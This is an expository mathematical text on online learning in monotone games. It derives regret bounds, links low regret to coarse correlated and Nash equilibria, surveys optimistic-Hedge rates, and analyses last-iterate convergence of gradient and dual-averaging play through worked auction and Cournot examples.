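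The game is monotone exactly when the polynomial $y\cdot J_s(x)y$ is non-negative for every feasible $x$ and every unit vector $y$. This can be proved by writing the polynomial as a sum of squares plus terms that the constraints on $x$ and $y$ make non-negative. Such an expression is a certificate of monotonicity. For each fixed bound on the degree of these terms, a semidefinite program searches for a certificate in polynomial time. Raising the bound finds more certificates but takes more computation. Every game whose $J_s$ is positive definite throughout has a certificate of some finite degree, and so do almost all monotone games, but nobody knows beforehand what degree is needed.

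Lin and colleagues respond to the objection that such conditions are artificial by listing applications. The Kelly auction is their best example, since its sharing rule makes the weighted condition hold whatever the bidders' valuations are. The seller can be sure of monotonicity without knowing the valuations, and the bidders need not check anything. The retailers have no such guarantee, because whether their game is monotone depends on the cross-price effects between every pair of products. A retailer who observes all the prices but only its own sales can estimate only one row of $A$.

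## What low regret guarantees about play

A retailer can keep its regret low without knowing whether its pricing game is monotone, because a regret bound depends only on the player's own costs. The proof applies to a single player, however the others act.

### The square-root bound

Fix player $i$ and write $x_t$ for their action in round $t$, $g_t$ for the gradient they receive and $u$ for any fixed alternative. Suppose no two of the player's actions are more than $D_i$ apart and no gradient is longer than $G_i$. Projection never takes a point further from a feasible $u$, so online gradient descent satisfies

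$$\|x_{t+1}-u\|^2 \le \|x_t-\eta_tg_t-u\|^2 = \|x_t-u\|^2-2\eta_t\,g_t\cdot(x_t-u)+\eta_t^2\|g_t\|^2.$$

Rearranging gives a bound on one round's contribution to the linearised regret:

$$g_t\cdot(x_t-u)\le \frac{\|x_t-u\|^2-\|x_{t+1}-u\|^2}{2\eta_t}+\frac{\eta_t}{2}\,G_i^2.$$

Now add up the rounds. If the step sizes never increase, each $\|x_t-u\|^2$ appears in the sum with the non-negative coefficient $\tfrac12(1/\eta_t-1/\eta_{t-1})$, where $1/\eta_0$ counts as zero. Replacing every squared distance by $D_i^2$ makes these coefficients telescope:

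$$\sum_{t=1}^T g_t\cdot(x_t-u)\le \frac{D_i^2}{2\eta_T}+\frac{G_i^2}{2}\sum_{t=1}^T\eta_t.$$

With $\eta_t = D_i/(G_i\sqrt t)$, the first term is $\tfrac12D_iG_i\sqrt T$. The second is at most $D_iG_i\sqrt T$, because $\sum_{t\le T}1/\sqrt t\le 2\sqrt T$. The linearised regret is therefore at most $\tfrac32D_iG_i\sqrt T$.

The argument so far holds for any vectors $g_t$ of length at most $G_i$. Convexity of the cost in the player's own action is used only in the last step, to show that regret is at most linearised regret. The proof does not use a potential function, monotonicity, or the other players' costs.

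In the small auction, bids lie between 0 and 3 and the derivative of a bidder's cost lies between $-3.5$ and about $0.72$. So $D_i = 3$, $G_i = 3.5$ and the bound is $15.75\sqrt T$. Over 10,000 rounds, a bidder loses at most 0.16 per round compared with the best fixed bid, even if the rival bids at random or to hurt the bidder.

### Logarithmic regret for strongly convex costs

Suppose the player's cost is also strongly convex in their own action, with curvature at least $\alpha>0$ whatever the others do. The cost then lies above its tangent by a quadratic margin:

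$$f_i(x_t,x_{-i,t})-f_i(u,x_{-i,t})\le g_t\cdot(x_t-u)-\frac\alpha2\|x_t-u\|^2.$$

Take the shorter steps $\eta_t = 1/(\alpha t)$ and sum as before. The coefficient of $\|x_t-u\|^2$ is now

$$\frac{\alpha t}{2}-\frac{\alpha(t-1)}{2}-\frac\alpha2 = 0,$$

so the distances drop out and

$$R_i(T)\le\sum_{t=1}^T\frac{G_i^2}{2\alpha t}\le\frac{G_i^2}{2\alpha}(1+\ln T).$$

In the auction, $\alpha = 36/343$ and the bound per round is 0.06 after 10,000 rounds. After 100 rounds it is 3.3, which is worse than the square-root bound of 1.6 because the curvature is small.

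This bound applies to regret but not to linearised regret, because the proof uses the curvature of the cost to cancel the distance terms, and linearised regret omits that curvature. The difference matters when drawing conclusions about equilibrium from regret.

### Coarse correlated equilibrium

When every player has low regret, the record of their joint play has a property of its own. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a distribution $\mu$ over action profiles from which no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed action:

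$$\mathbb E_{x\sim\mu}\,f_i(x)\le\mathbb E_{x\sim\mu}\,f_i(u,x_{-i})\quad\text{for every player } i \text{ and every } u\in X_i.$$

*Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg, 2026) describes $\mu$ as the plan of an intermediary who acts for all the players but cannot punish anyone who opts out. A player who opts out must choose an action without knowing which profile the intermediary has drawn.

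Let $\mu_T$ be the empirical distribution of play, which puts weight $1/T$ on each of $x_1,\dots,x_T$. By the definition of regret, the most that player $i$ could save under $\mu_T$ by committing to one action is $R_i(T)/T$. The largest saving over all players is the largest regret divided by $T$. *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha, 2026) uses the same identity for finite games. If every $R_i(T)/T$ tends to zero or below, every limit of $\mu_T$ is a coarse correlated equilibrium, because the costs are continuous and the action sets are compact. This holds in any game with convex costs. However, $\mu_T$ need not converge, since the set of coarse correlated equilibria may be large and $\mu_T$ can keep moving within it.

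The set can also contain very poor play. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, give a two-player game in which each player picks $A$, $B$, $A^-$ or $B^-$. Each player's cost is 1 if the letters differ and 0 if they match, plus $\varepsilon > 0$ if that player picked a minus version. The minus versions are strictly dominated, because dropping the minus sign saves $\varepsilon$ whatever the other player does. Suppose the players choose $(A^-,A^-)$ in half the rounds and $(B^-,B^-)$ in the other half, so that each has a cost of $\varepsilon$ per round. A player who had always chosen $A$ or always chosen $B$ would have mismatched in half the rounds, for an average cost of $\tfrac12$. So for $\varepsilon\le\tfrac12$ neither player has any regret, although both play a strictly dominated action in every round.

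Each player could do better by dropping the minus sign and keeping the letter, but this improvement doesn't count toward regret because it isn't a fixed action. Algorithms may well behave better than their guarantee. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that in two-player finite games, players following any of a large class of rules stop using dominated actions in the long run. These rules choose only actions that the player regrets not having used more.

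### From regret to Nash equilibrium

In a monotone game, low linearised regret leads to a stronger conclusion. Let $R$ be the sum of the players' linearised regrets after $T$ rounds. By the definition of $R$, every feasible profile $x$ satisfies

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^TF(x_t)\cdot(x_t-x)\le\frac RT.$$

Monotonicity gives $F(x)\cdot(x_t-x)\le F(x_t)\cdot(x_t-x)$ in each round. This replaces the changing field $F(x_t)$ by the fixed vector $F(x)$, and the average then passes inside the product:

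$$F(x)\cdot(\bar x_T-x)\le\frac RT\quad\text{for every } x\in X.$$

Average play $\bar x_T$ is thus a Minty solution up to an error of $R/T$. If $R/T$ tends to zero, every limit point $x^*$ of average play satisfies $F(x)\cdot(x-x^*)\ge0$ for all $x$. Since $F$ is continuous, Minty's lemma implies that $x^*$ solves the variational inequality and is therefore a Nash equilibrium. If the game has only one equilibrium, average play converges to it, though daily play may continue to cycle.

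To turn this into a rate for the gap, assume that $F$ is $L$-Lipschitz and that no two feasible profiles are more than $D$ apart. Take any feasible $y$ and a point $z = \bar x_T+s(y-\bar x_T)$ a fraction $s$ of the way towards it. The inequality above, applied at $x=z$, gives $s\,F(z)\cdot(\bar x_T-y)\le R/T$. Moving from $z$ back to $\bar x_T$ changes $F$ by at most $Ls\|y-\bar x_T\|$, so

$$F(\bar x_T)\cdot(\bar x_T-y)\le\frac{R}{sT}+LsD^2.$$

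The right-hand side is smallest at $s=\sqrt{R/(TLD^2)}$, which is a permissible fraction when $R/T\le LD^2$. For such $T$,

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\bar x_T)\le2D\sqrt{\frac{LR}{T}}.$$

With $R$ of order $\sqrt T$, the gap shrinks at a rate of $T^{-1/4}$.

For quadratic costs the square root is unnecessary. The field $F$ is then affine, and for fixed $u$ the function $F(x)\cdot(x-u)$ is a quadratic in $x$ with second-derivative matrix $J+J^\top$. Monotonicity makes that matrix positive semidefinite, so the function is convex and its value at $\bar x_T$ is at most its average value over the $T$ rounds, which gives $\mathrm{Gap}(\bar x_T)\le R/T$. In the ring of three firms with capacity 2 and $c=1$, each firm has $D_i=2$ and $G_i=4$, so $R\le36\sqrt T$. After 10,000 rounds the affine argument bounds the gap by 0.36. The general argument gives a bound of about 6.8, which is weak because the gap at zero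 output is only 12.

### What breaks without each premise

**Low regret for every player.** Consider two players with actions in $[-1,1]$ and costs

$$f_i(x) = \tfrac12x_i^2+a\,x_1x_2.$$

For $|a|<1$ this game is strongly monotone and its only equilibrium is $(0,0)$. Let $a=0.8$. If player 2 always plays 1, player 1's best response is $-0.8$. Player 1 has no regret playing it, but play stays at $(-0.8,1)$, away from the equilibrium.

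**Monotonicity.** When both costs are $-x_1x_2$, players can have no regret while their average play is far from any equilibrium, as the example with $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ showed. Those players followed a contrived schedule, but natural learning rules can fail too. In Lloyd Shapley's three-action game, the only equilibrium is uniform randomisation. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show that under their class of rules, average play either approaches this equilibrium or keeps moving around a hexagon. Without monotonicity, the first inequality of the argument still holds for the distribution of play, where it is known as an expected variational inequality, but it no longer restricts the average profile.

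If monotonicity holds only in the weighted form, with each player's gradient multiplied by a constant $r_i>0$, the same argument works with the $r_i$-weighted sum of linearised regrets in place of $R$. Here too, the players need not know the weights.

**Continuity.** With the earlier cost $|x|$, whose slope jumps at 0, a single player can drive their average to the minimum. But the gap is at least 1 at every point because the slope never becomes small, so the bound on the gap fails. The limit here is still an equilibrium, because a Minty solution is a Nash equilibrium whenever the costs are convex and continuous, even if their slopes jump.

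The argument needs linearised regret. It fails with ordinary regret, which compares the costs that the player would actually have paid, even in a strongly monotone game. For example, when $a=0.8$, the players could choose $(1,-1)$ in three rounds out of four and $(-1,1)$ in the fourth. Each then pays $\tfrac12-0.8=-0.3$ in every round. Player 1 faces an average opponent action of $-\tfrac12$, so a fixed action $u$ would have cost $\tfrac12u^2-0.4u$ per round, which is never below $-0.08$. By symmetry, the same bound holds for player 2. Both players therefore have negative regret that grows in size with $T$, and both do better than the zero cost they would pay at equilibrium. Yet their average play is $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$, not the equilibrium $(0,0)$.

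The problem shows up in linearised regret. At $(1,-1)$ player 1's gradient is $0.2$, and at $(-1,1)$ it is $-0.2$. Against $u=-1$, the linearised regret is 0.3 per round. Players who use online gradient descent with steps proportional to $1/\sqrt t$ cannot produce this pattern for long, because the square-root bound also applies to linearised regret. The logarithmic bound for strongly convex costs does not by itself rule out this pattern.

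*Online Monotone Games* argues that ordinary regret is weak because it tests only one player's change at a time, with everyone else's actions held fixed. It proposes a measure that lets all players change together, by integrating $F$ along the straight line from a comparison profile $u$ to $x_t$. For each player, the integral counts only the effect of their own movement. In a monotone game the integral is at most $F(x_t)\cdot(x_t-u)$, so gradient descent keeps the new measure at order $\sqrt T$ even if the players face a different monotone game in every round.

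### When ordinary regret is enough

Even-Dar, Mansour and Nadav (2009) found that ordinary regret suffices in socially concave games. In cost form, a game is socially concave if some weighted sum of the players' costs $\sum_i\lambda_if_i(x)$, with every $\lambda_i>0$, is convex in the whole profile, and each player's cost is concave in the others' actions. This is Goodman's criterion without the strictness requirement.

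The name refers to the weighted sum of the players' payoffs, which is concave. In such a game, average play converges to Nash equilibrium whenever all players have low regret, whatever algorithms they use.

The proof uses Jensen's inequality twice. For any alternative $y_i$, low regret and then concavity in the others' actions give

$$\frac1T\sum_tf_i(x_t)\le\frac1T\sum_tf_i(y_i,x_{-i,t})+\frac{R_i(T)}T\le f_i(y_i,\bar x_{-i,T})+\frac{R_i(T)}T.$$

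Multiply by $\lambda_i$ and add over players. Convexity of the weighted sum makes the left-hand side at least $\sum_i\lambda_if_i(\bar x_T)$, and hence

$$\sum_i\lambda_i\Big(f_i(\bar x_T)-\min_{y_i}f_i(y_i,\bar x_{-i,T})\Big)\le\frac1T\sum_i\lambda_iR_i(T).$$

Every bracket on the left is non-negative, so no player can reduce their loss much by deviating from $\bar x_T$. If regret grows like $\sqrt T$, the possible reduction shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$. The proof uses neither gradients nor a Lipschitz constant.

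Even-Dar and colleagues show that Cournot competition with linear demand and a linear resource allocation game are socially concave. The result is useful for these games because best-response play, in which each player responds optimally to the previous round, can diverge in them. *Learning Stationary Nash Equilibrium Policies in $n$-Player Stochastic Games with Independent Chains* (2022) adds two-player zero-sum stochastic games, after a suitable change of variables. *Exponential Convergence of Gradient Methods in Concave Network Zero-sum Games* (2020) proves the corresponding result for zero-sum polymatrix games in which each pairwise payoff is concave in the player's own action.

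For smooth costs, social concavity is a stronger assumption than weighted monotonicity. Let $H$ be the second-derivative matrix of $\sum_i\lambda_if_i$, and multiply player $i$'s rows of $J$ by $\lambda_i$ to get $J_\lambda$. Collecting terms gives

$$v\cdot J_\lambda v=\tfrac12\,v\cdot Hv+\tfrac12\sum_i\lambda_i\big(v_i\cdot\nabla^2_{ii}f_i\,v_i-v_{-i}\cdot\nabla^2_{-i,-i}f_i\,v_{-i}\big),$$

and social concavity makes every term on the right non-negative. The converse fails. In the two-player example the costs sum to $\tfrac12x_1^2+\tfrac12x_2^2+2ax_1x_2$, which is convex only for $|a|\le\tfrac12$, and unequal weights do not help. Between $\tfrac12$ and 1 the game is strongly monotone, but ordinary regret no longer identifies its equilibrium.

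### Unique correlated equilibria, and why they do not settle the coarse case

A correlated equilibrium, Robert Aumann's concept of 1974, must withstand more deviations than a coarse one. An intermediary draws a profile from $\mu$ and tells each player their own part, and a player may respond to each recommendation differently. For every function $\xi_i$ from recommendations to actions,

$$\mathbb E_\mu\,f_i(x)\le\mathbb E_\mu\,f_i(\xi_i(x_i),x_{-i}).$$

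Constant functions $\xi_i$ give back the coarse definition, so every correlated equilibrium is a coarse one.

*Correlated equilibrium and potential games* (1997) shows that when players minimise costs, a game with compact action sets and a strictly convex potential has only one correlated equilibrium, which always recommends the minimiser of the potential. Ui (2008), in *Correlated equilibrium and concave games*, extends this to every strictly monotone game, with or without a potential. The proof starts from the equilibrium $x^*$ and a distribution $\mu$ that puts some weight on other profiles. Strict monotonicity makes $F(x)\cdot(x-x^*)$ positive at every profile other than $x^*$, so its expectation under $\mu$ is positive. At least one player $i$ must then have $\mathbb E_\mu\,F_i(x)\cdot(x_i-x_i^*)>0$. That player can lower their expected cost by moving each recommendation a small fraction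 of the way towards $x_i^*$, so $\mu$ is not a correlated equilibrium. Ui also allows each player's gradient to carry a positive weight that varies with their own action, which is a weaker condition than Rosen's constant weights.

The game has one correlated equilibrium and many coarse correlated equilibria. The profitable deviation, $x_i+s(x_i^*-x_i)$, depends on the recommendation. Under the coarse definition, a player must commit to a single action before seeing the recommendation, so this deviation isn't available. At $a=0.8$, a player told to choose $1$ would rather choose $0.9$, which lowers the cost from $-0.3$ to $-0.315$, and a player told to choose $-1$ would rather choose $-0.9$, but no single action achieves both gains.

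Linearised regret does test deviations of this kind. Divided by $T$, it measures how fast the player's average cost would fall if they shifted every past action slightly towards $u$, which is why it succeeded where ordinary regret failed. Low linearised regret also guarantees more than convergence of averages. In a strictly monotone game with $R/T$ tending to zero, the average of $F(x_t)\cdot(x_t-x^*)$ tends to zero. That product stays above a positive constant outside any neighbourhood of $x^*$, so the fraction of rounds spent outside the neighbourhood also tends to zero.

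Economists have studied the extra coarse equilibria as possible tools for a mediator. *Improving Nash by coarse correlation* (2014) considers symmetric two-player quadratic games with concave potentials. In these games, coarse equilibria can improve on Nash payoffs, while correlated equilibria cannot. The best coarse equilibrium needs only two action profiles, like the example above. *Equilibrium Design by Coarse Correlation in Quadratic Games* (Dokka, Moulin and colleagues, 2020) finds that coarse equilibria can substantially raise contributions to a public good or to pollution abatement.

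The borderline case $a=\tfrac12$ corresponds to a Cournot duopoly with linear demand and constant unit costs, with quantities measured from their equilibrium values. Ray and Sen Gupta (2013), in *Coarse correlated equilibria in linear duopoly games*, prove that certain distributions centred on the Nash equilibrium are coarse correlated equilibria of this game, and that any small one-sided perturbation destroys them. For example, if the players alternate between $(d,-d)$ and $(-d,d)$, each has a loss of $\tfrac12d^2-\tfrac12d^2=0$, the same as from the best fixed action. If either player's average were nonzero, there would be regret. Average play is therefore the Nash equilibrium, as social concavity requires, even though the firms may never play it.

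Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg show exactly when such extra equilibria disappear. A finite game has a unique coarse correlated equilibrium at a pure profile $x^*$ if and only if some positive weights $\gamma_i$ satisfy

$$\sum_i\gamma_i\big(f_i(x)-f_i(x_i^*,x_{-i})\big)>0\quad\text{for every } x\ne x^*.$$

The "if" half also works for continuous actions. Under a coarse equilibrium, each player's term has an expectation of at most zero, and so does the weighted sum. The distribution therefore can't put any probability away from $x^*$, where the sum is positive. With convex costs, each term is at most $F_i(x)\cdot(x_i-x_i^*)$, so the condition is stricter than a weighted form of global variational stability. In the two-player example, the condition is $\tfrac12(x_1^2+x_2^2)+2ax_1x_2>0$, which holds for $|a|<\tfrac12$, while the stability condition $x_1^2+x_2^2+2ax_1x_2>0$ holds for $|a|<1$. Strict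 social concavity is a special case of the stricter condition and covers linear Cournot markets when the firms' production costs are strictly convex.

A unique coarse equilibrium in mixed strategies is even rarer. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg prove that exactly two players can randomise in such an equilibrium, each over two actions, as in matching pennies. Rock-paper-scissors has more than one coarse equilibrium, including one in which the two players' choices always match and each option comes up a third of the time.

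### How small regret becomes when everyone learns

No rule can guarantee regret of lower order than $\sqrt T$ against an arbitrary opponent. Optimistic methods can do better when all players use the same slowly moving rule, because they treat the latest loss as a forecast of the next. The results with the sharpest constants are for finite games in which $n$ players choose mixed strategies over at most $d$ actions each. After every round, players observe the exact expected loss of each of their own actions.

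In 2015 Vasilis Syrgkanis and colleagues proved that optimistic methods keep the sum of all players' regrets bounded and each player's regret at order $T^{1/4}$. The $T^{1/4}$ rate comes from balancing two terms. With step size $\eta$, strategies move by about $\eta$ per round, so forecasts are off by about $\eta$. These errors contribute $\eta\cdot\eta^2$ per round, or $\eta^3T$ in total, and the starting point contributes $1/\eta$. The two terms are equal at $\eta=T^{-1/4}$. Constantinos Daskalakis and colleagues (2021) improved $T^{1/4}$ to $(\log T)^4$ for Optimistic Hedge, the optimistic form of exponential weights, by showing that losses also vary smoothly at higher orders. In 2022 Gabriele Farina and colleagues reached $\log T$ with a different method, but their bound has a factor of $d$ in place of $\log d$.

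Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina (2025), in *Faster Rates for No-Regret Learning in General Games via Cautious Optimism*, removed most of that penalty by slowing the learning of players who are doing too well. They did this because a bounded sum of regrets does not bound each one. If one player's regret is very negative, another's can be large and positive. In *Cautious Optimism* (2025), they extended the technique to a broad class of learning rules and kept the sum of regrets bounded even when players use different rules from that class.

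In 2026, Liu and colleagues and Abbadi and colleagues proved the first bounds that do not grow with $T$, of order $n^{21}(\log d)^4$ and $n^3(\log d)^2$ respectively. Ha then showed that plain Optimistic Hedge achieves a $\log T$ bound if the players fix a common step size of order $1/(\sqrt n\log T)$ before they start. Ha and Luo (2026), in *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, later combined Optimistic Hedge with a simple formula that shortens a player's steps as their regret moves away from zero. This matched the best constant bound, which Soleymani and Piliouras had obtained by another method.

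| Result in finite games | Method | Order of each player's regret |
|---|---|---|
| Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2015 | Optimistic mirror descent | $\sqrt n\,\log d\;T^{1/4}$ |
| Daskalakis and colleagues, 2021 | Optimistic Hedge | $n\log d\,(\log T)^4$ |
| Farina and colleagues, 2022 | Optimistic method with a logarithmic regulariser | $n\,d\log T$ |
| Soleymani and colleagues, 2025 | Optimistic Hedge with cautious pacing | $n(\log d)^2\log T$ |
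| Ha, 2026 | Optimistic Hedge, step size tuned to $T$ | $\sqrt n\,\log d\,\log T$ |
| Ha and Luo, 2026 | Optimistic Hedge with adaptive steps | $\sqrt n\,\log d$ |

The adaptive steps matter because a fixed step size can give a much larger bound. Optimistic Hedge with a fixed step size also has regret that stays bounded as $T$ grows, but Dagan and colleagues (2026) found games with three or more players in which that bound is exponential in $nd$. Ha and Luo bound regret by an explicit constant, $5120\sqrt n\log d$, and their method also keeps regret at order $\sqrt{T\log d}$ when the other players don't use it. For two players with ten actions each, the constant is about 16,700. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so any method meets this bound for the first 16,700 rounds.

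Guarantees of this type are weaker for general convex games, where actions are continuous and costs need not be linear in them. Soleymani and colleagues note that the method of Farina and colleagues covers these games, with regret still logarithmic in $T$. The constant bounds apply to finite games, and Ha and Luo give an efficient version for some very large ones, including multi-stage games such as poker. Accelerated gradient methods offer other regret guarantees in monotone games.

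Lower regret speeds up convergence without changing what play converges to. Constant regret brings the empirical distribution of play in a finite game to within order $1/T$ of a coarse correlated equilibrium, which can still include dominated actions. Lower regret is more valuable in two-player zero-sum games, because average play is a Nash equilibrium up to the players' summed regrets divided by $T$. *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (Tsuchiya, Luo and Ito, 2026) uses this classical result to get a rate of $1/T$ without knowing the size of the payoffs. For finite games with more players, the paper instead controls swap regret, which compares play with every rule for replacing one action by another. Keeping swap regret at order $\log T$ leads to correlated equilibrium. However, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no learning rule in which players ignore one another's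 payoffs converges to Nash equilibrium in every finite game.

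## When plain gradient and mirror play settles at equilibrium

In a monotone game, low linearised regret brings average play to equilibrium. Whether the actions themselves settle there depends on how strongly the gradient field $F$ pulls play towards the equilibrium and how strongly it turns play around it. With small enough steps, plain online gradient descent settles in every strongly monotone game with a Lipschitz $F$. In strictly monotone games, the steps may have to shrink over time, and in games that are only monotone, play may never settle.

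### A constant step under strong monotonicity

Suppose $F$ is $\mu$-strongly monotone and $L$-Lipschitz, and all players use online gradient descent with the same constant step size $\eta$. The equilibrium $x^*$ is a fixed point of the update, and projection never moves two points further apart. With $d_t = x_t - x^*$,

$$\|d_{t+1}\|^2 \le \big\|d_t - \eta\,(F(x_t)-F(x^*))\big\|^2 = \|d_t\|^2 - 2\eta\,(F(x_t)-F(x^*))\cdot d_t + \eta^2\|F(x_t)-F(x^*)\|^2.$$

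Strong monotonicity bounds the middle term and the Lipschitz condition bounds the last one, so

$$\|d_{t+1}\|^2 \le \big(1 - 2\eta\mu + \eta^2L^2\big)\,\|d_t\|^2.$$

The factor is below 1 for every step size between 0 and $2\mu/L^2$. It is smallest at $\eta = \mu/L^2$, where it equals $1 - \mu^2/L^2$. The distance to equilibrium therefore shrinks at least geometrically, which is called linear convergence. *Fast Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Monotone Games* (2025) cites this as a known property of the projection method.

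The proof compares $x_t$ only with $x^*$, and quasi-strong monotonicity restricts $F$ only through that comparison. This condition is therefore enough for a linear rate when the equilibrium is in the interior, as *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Learning in Co-coercive Games* also notes.

### Rotation costs step size

In the ring of three firms with $c = 2$, the constants are $\mu = 2$ and $L = 4$, so any step size below $\tfrac14$ works. The firms start at $(2, 1, 0)$, which is 1.41 from the equilibrium $(1,1,1)$, and have no limits on their output. With $\eta = \tfrac18$, the factor is $1 - \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 = 0.75$ for the squared distance and 0.866 for the distance. The bound is exact from this starting point, and after ten rounds the distance is 0.34.

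The path is a spiral. The gradient field at the start is $(4, -4, 0)$, so the next outputs are $(1.5, 1.5, 0)$. Firm 2 moves away from its equilibrium output because the other two firms' outputs have raised its price. Each round turns the displacement from equilibrium by 30 degrees. After six rounds the outputs are about $(0.58, 1, 1.42)$, and firms 1 and 3 have each crossed to the other side of their equilibrium output. After twelve rounds the outputs are about $(1.18, 1, 0.82)$.

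With $\eta = 0.3$, the distance grows by a factor of 1.11 each round. Limits on output would stop the firms' outputs from growing without bound, but this step size would still push the firms away from $(1,1,1)$ whenever they came near it with unequal outputs. When $c = 0$, the same step size multiplies the distance by 0.4 each round, and play converges quickly.

The strong monotonicity constant is 2 in both cases. The rotation increases $L = \sqrt{4 + 3c^2}$, which limits the step size. At the best step size, the firms reach equilibrium in one round when $c = 0$. Halving their distance from equilibrium takes about five rounds when $c = 2$ and about 105 when $c = 10$.

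Players who move straight to their best response may step too far. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence Analysis of the Best Response Algorithm for Time-Varying Games*, study players who respond optimally to the others' previous actions. They prove geometric convergence when the strong monotonicity constant is large enough, and show that play may oscillate when it is not. In the ring, each firm's cost has curvature 2 in its own output, so a best response equals a gradient step of size $\tfrac12$. One round multiplies the length of a displacement from equilibrium such as $(1, 0, -1)$ by $\sqrt3\,c/2$. Best-response play therefore converges only for $c$ below about 1.15. At $c = 2$ the distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of 1.73 a round, although the game is strongly monotone at all these values of $c$.

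### Dual averaging with noisy gradients

Under weaker conditions than strong monotonicity, players can still converge if their steps shrink, even when the gradients they observe are noisy. Mertikopoulos and Zhou prove this for dual averaging, the lazy variant of mirror descent. Player $i$'s running total of gradient steps is a score vector $y_i$, which a strongly convex function $h_i$ turns into an action:

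$$y_{i,t+1} = y_{i,t} - \eta_t\,\hat g_{i,t}, \qquad x_{i,t} = Q_i(y_{i,t}) = \arg\max_{x_i\in X_i}\big\{y_{i,t}\cdot x_i - h_i(x_i)\big\}.$$

With $h_i(x_i) = \tfrac12\|x_i\|^2$, the map $Q_i$ is the projection onto $X_i$. The observed gradients are $\hat g_t = F(x_t) + \xi_t$, where the error $\xi_t$ has bounded variance and has mean zero given the history of play. Errors in different rounds need not be independent.

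Suppose the equilibrium $x^*$ is globally variationally stable, so that $F(x)\cdot(x - x^*)$ is positive at every other feasible profile. If $F$ is Lipschitz and the step sizes satisfy

$$\sum_{t=1}^\infty \eta_t = \infty \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{t=1}^\infty \eta_t^2 < \infty,$$

then actual play converges to $x^*$ with probability 1. The theorem also requires a mild condition on $h$, which squared distance satisfies on a box and entropy satisfies on the simplex. Steps proportional to $1/t^\beta$ meet the requirement for $\tfrac12 < \beta \le 1$. Every strictly monotone game qualifies, including the small auction, so two bidders who see only noisy estimates of their own slopes will still end up bidding 1 each.

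### The Fenchel coupling as a distance

To prove convergence, one needs a distance to $x^*$ that tends to fall. The distance between actions is unsuitable for dual averaging, because a score can keep moving while its action stays fixed at the boundary. Mertikopoulos and Zhou use the Fenchel coupling, which compares a target action profile $p$ with the score vector $y$:

$$C_h(p, y) = h(p) + h^*(y) - y\cdot p, \qquad h^*(y) = \max_{x\in X}\{y\cdot x - h(x)\},$$

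where $h$ is the sum of the players' $h_i$. The coupling is never negative, and it is at least $\tfrac K2\|Q(y)-p\|^2$ if $h$ has curvature at least $K$. When $Q(y)$ is in the interior, the coupling equals the Bregman divergence $D_h(p, Q(y))$.

The Bregman divergence and the coupling can differ at the boundary. Let one player choose from $[0,1]$ with $h(x) = \tfrac12x^2$, and suppose the score is $-3$, so that the action is 0. For the target $p = \tfrac12$, the Bregman divergence is 0.125 and the coupling is 1.625. The coupling is larger by 1.5 because the score must rise by 3 before the action leaves the boundary.

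One round of dual averaging changes the coupling by a bounded amount:

$$C_h(x^*, y_{t+1}) \le C_h(x^*, y_t) - \eta_t\,F(x_t)\cdot(x_t-x^*) - \eta_t\,\xi_t\cdot(x_t-x^*) + \frac{\eta_t^2}{2K}\|\hat g_t\|^2.$$

The step-size conditions come from this inequality. If play stayed away from $x^*$, the product $F(x_t)\cdot(x_t-x^*)$ would stay above a positive constant. Since the steps have an infinite sum, the coupling would then eventually become negative, which is impossible. So play returns close to $x^*$ again and again. Because the squared steps have a finite sum, the accumulated noise and the last term both converge, so late shocks are too small to drive play away. Mertikopoulos and Zhou complete the proof by showing that play follows the continuous-time path $\dot y = -F(Q(y))$ more and more closely.

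If the equilibrium is only locally variationally stable, the guarantee is weaker, because one unlucky draw can throw play out of the region that leads to it. For any probability below 1, play that starts close enough to the equilibrium converges to it with at least that probability if the steps are small enough. In a finite game, the variationally stable equilibria are exactly the strict ones, where each player's action is their only best response. Dual averaging also eliminates strictly dominated actions, since the score of a dominated action falls further and further behind that of the action that dominates it. Its long-run outcomes therefore exclude coarse correlated equilibria made up entirely of such actions, which a regret bound alone does not rule out.

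### Why the steps may have to shrink without noise

With exact gradients, Mertikopoulos and Zhou need only $\sum_{t\le T}\eta_t^2\big/\sum_{t\le T}\eta_t \to 0$, which allows steps like $1/t^\beta$ for $0 < \beta \le 1$. The condition excludes constant steps, which fail in some strictly monotone games.

Take two players on $[-1,1]$ with costs $\tfrac14x_1^4 + x_1x_2$ and $\tfrac14x_2^4 - x_1x_2$. The equilibrium $(0,0)$ is globally stable because $F(x)\cdot x = x_1^4 + x_2^4$. Away from the boundary, a step of size $\eta$ changes the squared distance by

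$$-2\eta\,(x_1^4 + x_2^4) + \eta^2\|F(x)\|^2.$$

Near the equilibrium, $\|F(x)\|^2$ is close to $\|x\|^2$, which is much larger than the fourth powers, so play moves outwards. Further out, the fourth-power term dominates and play moves back inwards. Averaged over a full turn, the two terms balance at a radius of about $\sqrt{2\eta/3}$, which shrinks with the step size $\eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$, play ends up circling the equilibrium at a distance of about 0.26.

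### Monotonicity alone is not enough

In a purely antisymmetric game, $F(x) = A(x - x^*)$ with $A^\top = -A$, so the product $F(x)\cdot(x-x^*)$ is zero at every profile and nothing pulls play inwards. Away from the boundary, continuous play keeps a constant distance from the equilibrium, and each discrete step leads outwards:

$$\|d_t - \eta_tAd_t\|^2 = \|d_t\|^2 + \eta_t^2\|Ad_t\|^2.$$

Shrinking the steps does not make play settle at equilibrium. In the zero-sum game with costs $x_1x_2$ and $-x_1x_2$, each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium at the origin by $1 + \eta_t^2$. With $\eta_t = 1/t$, the product of these factors converges to $\sinh(\pi)/\pi \approx 3.68$, so players who start at $(0.5, 0)$ drift outward until their distance approaches 0.96. They keep circling because the angles they turn through add up like $\sum 1/t$, which diverges, but each lap takes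 far more rounds than the last.

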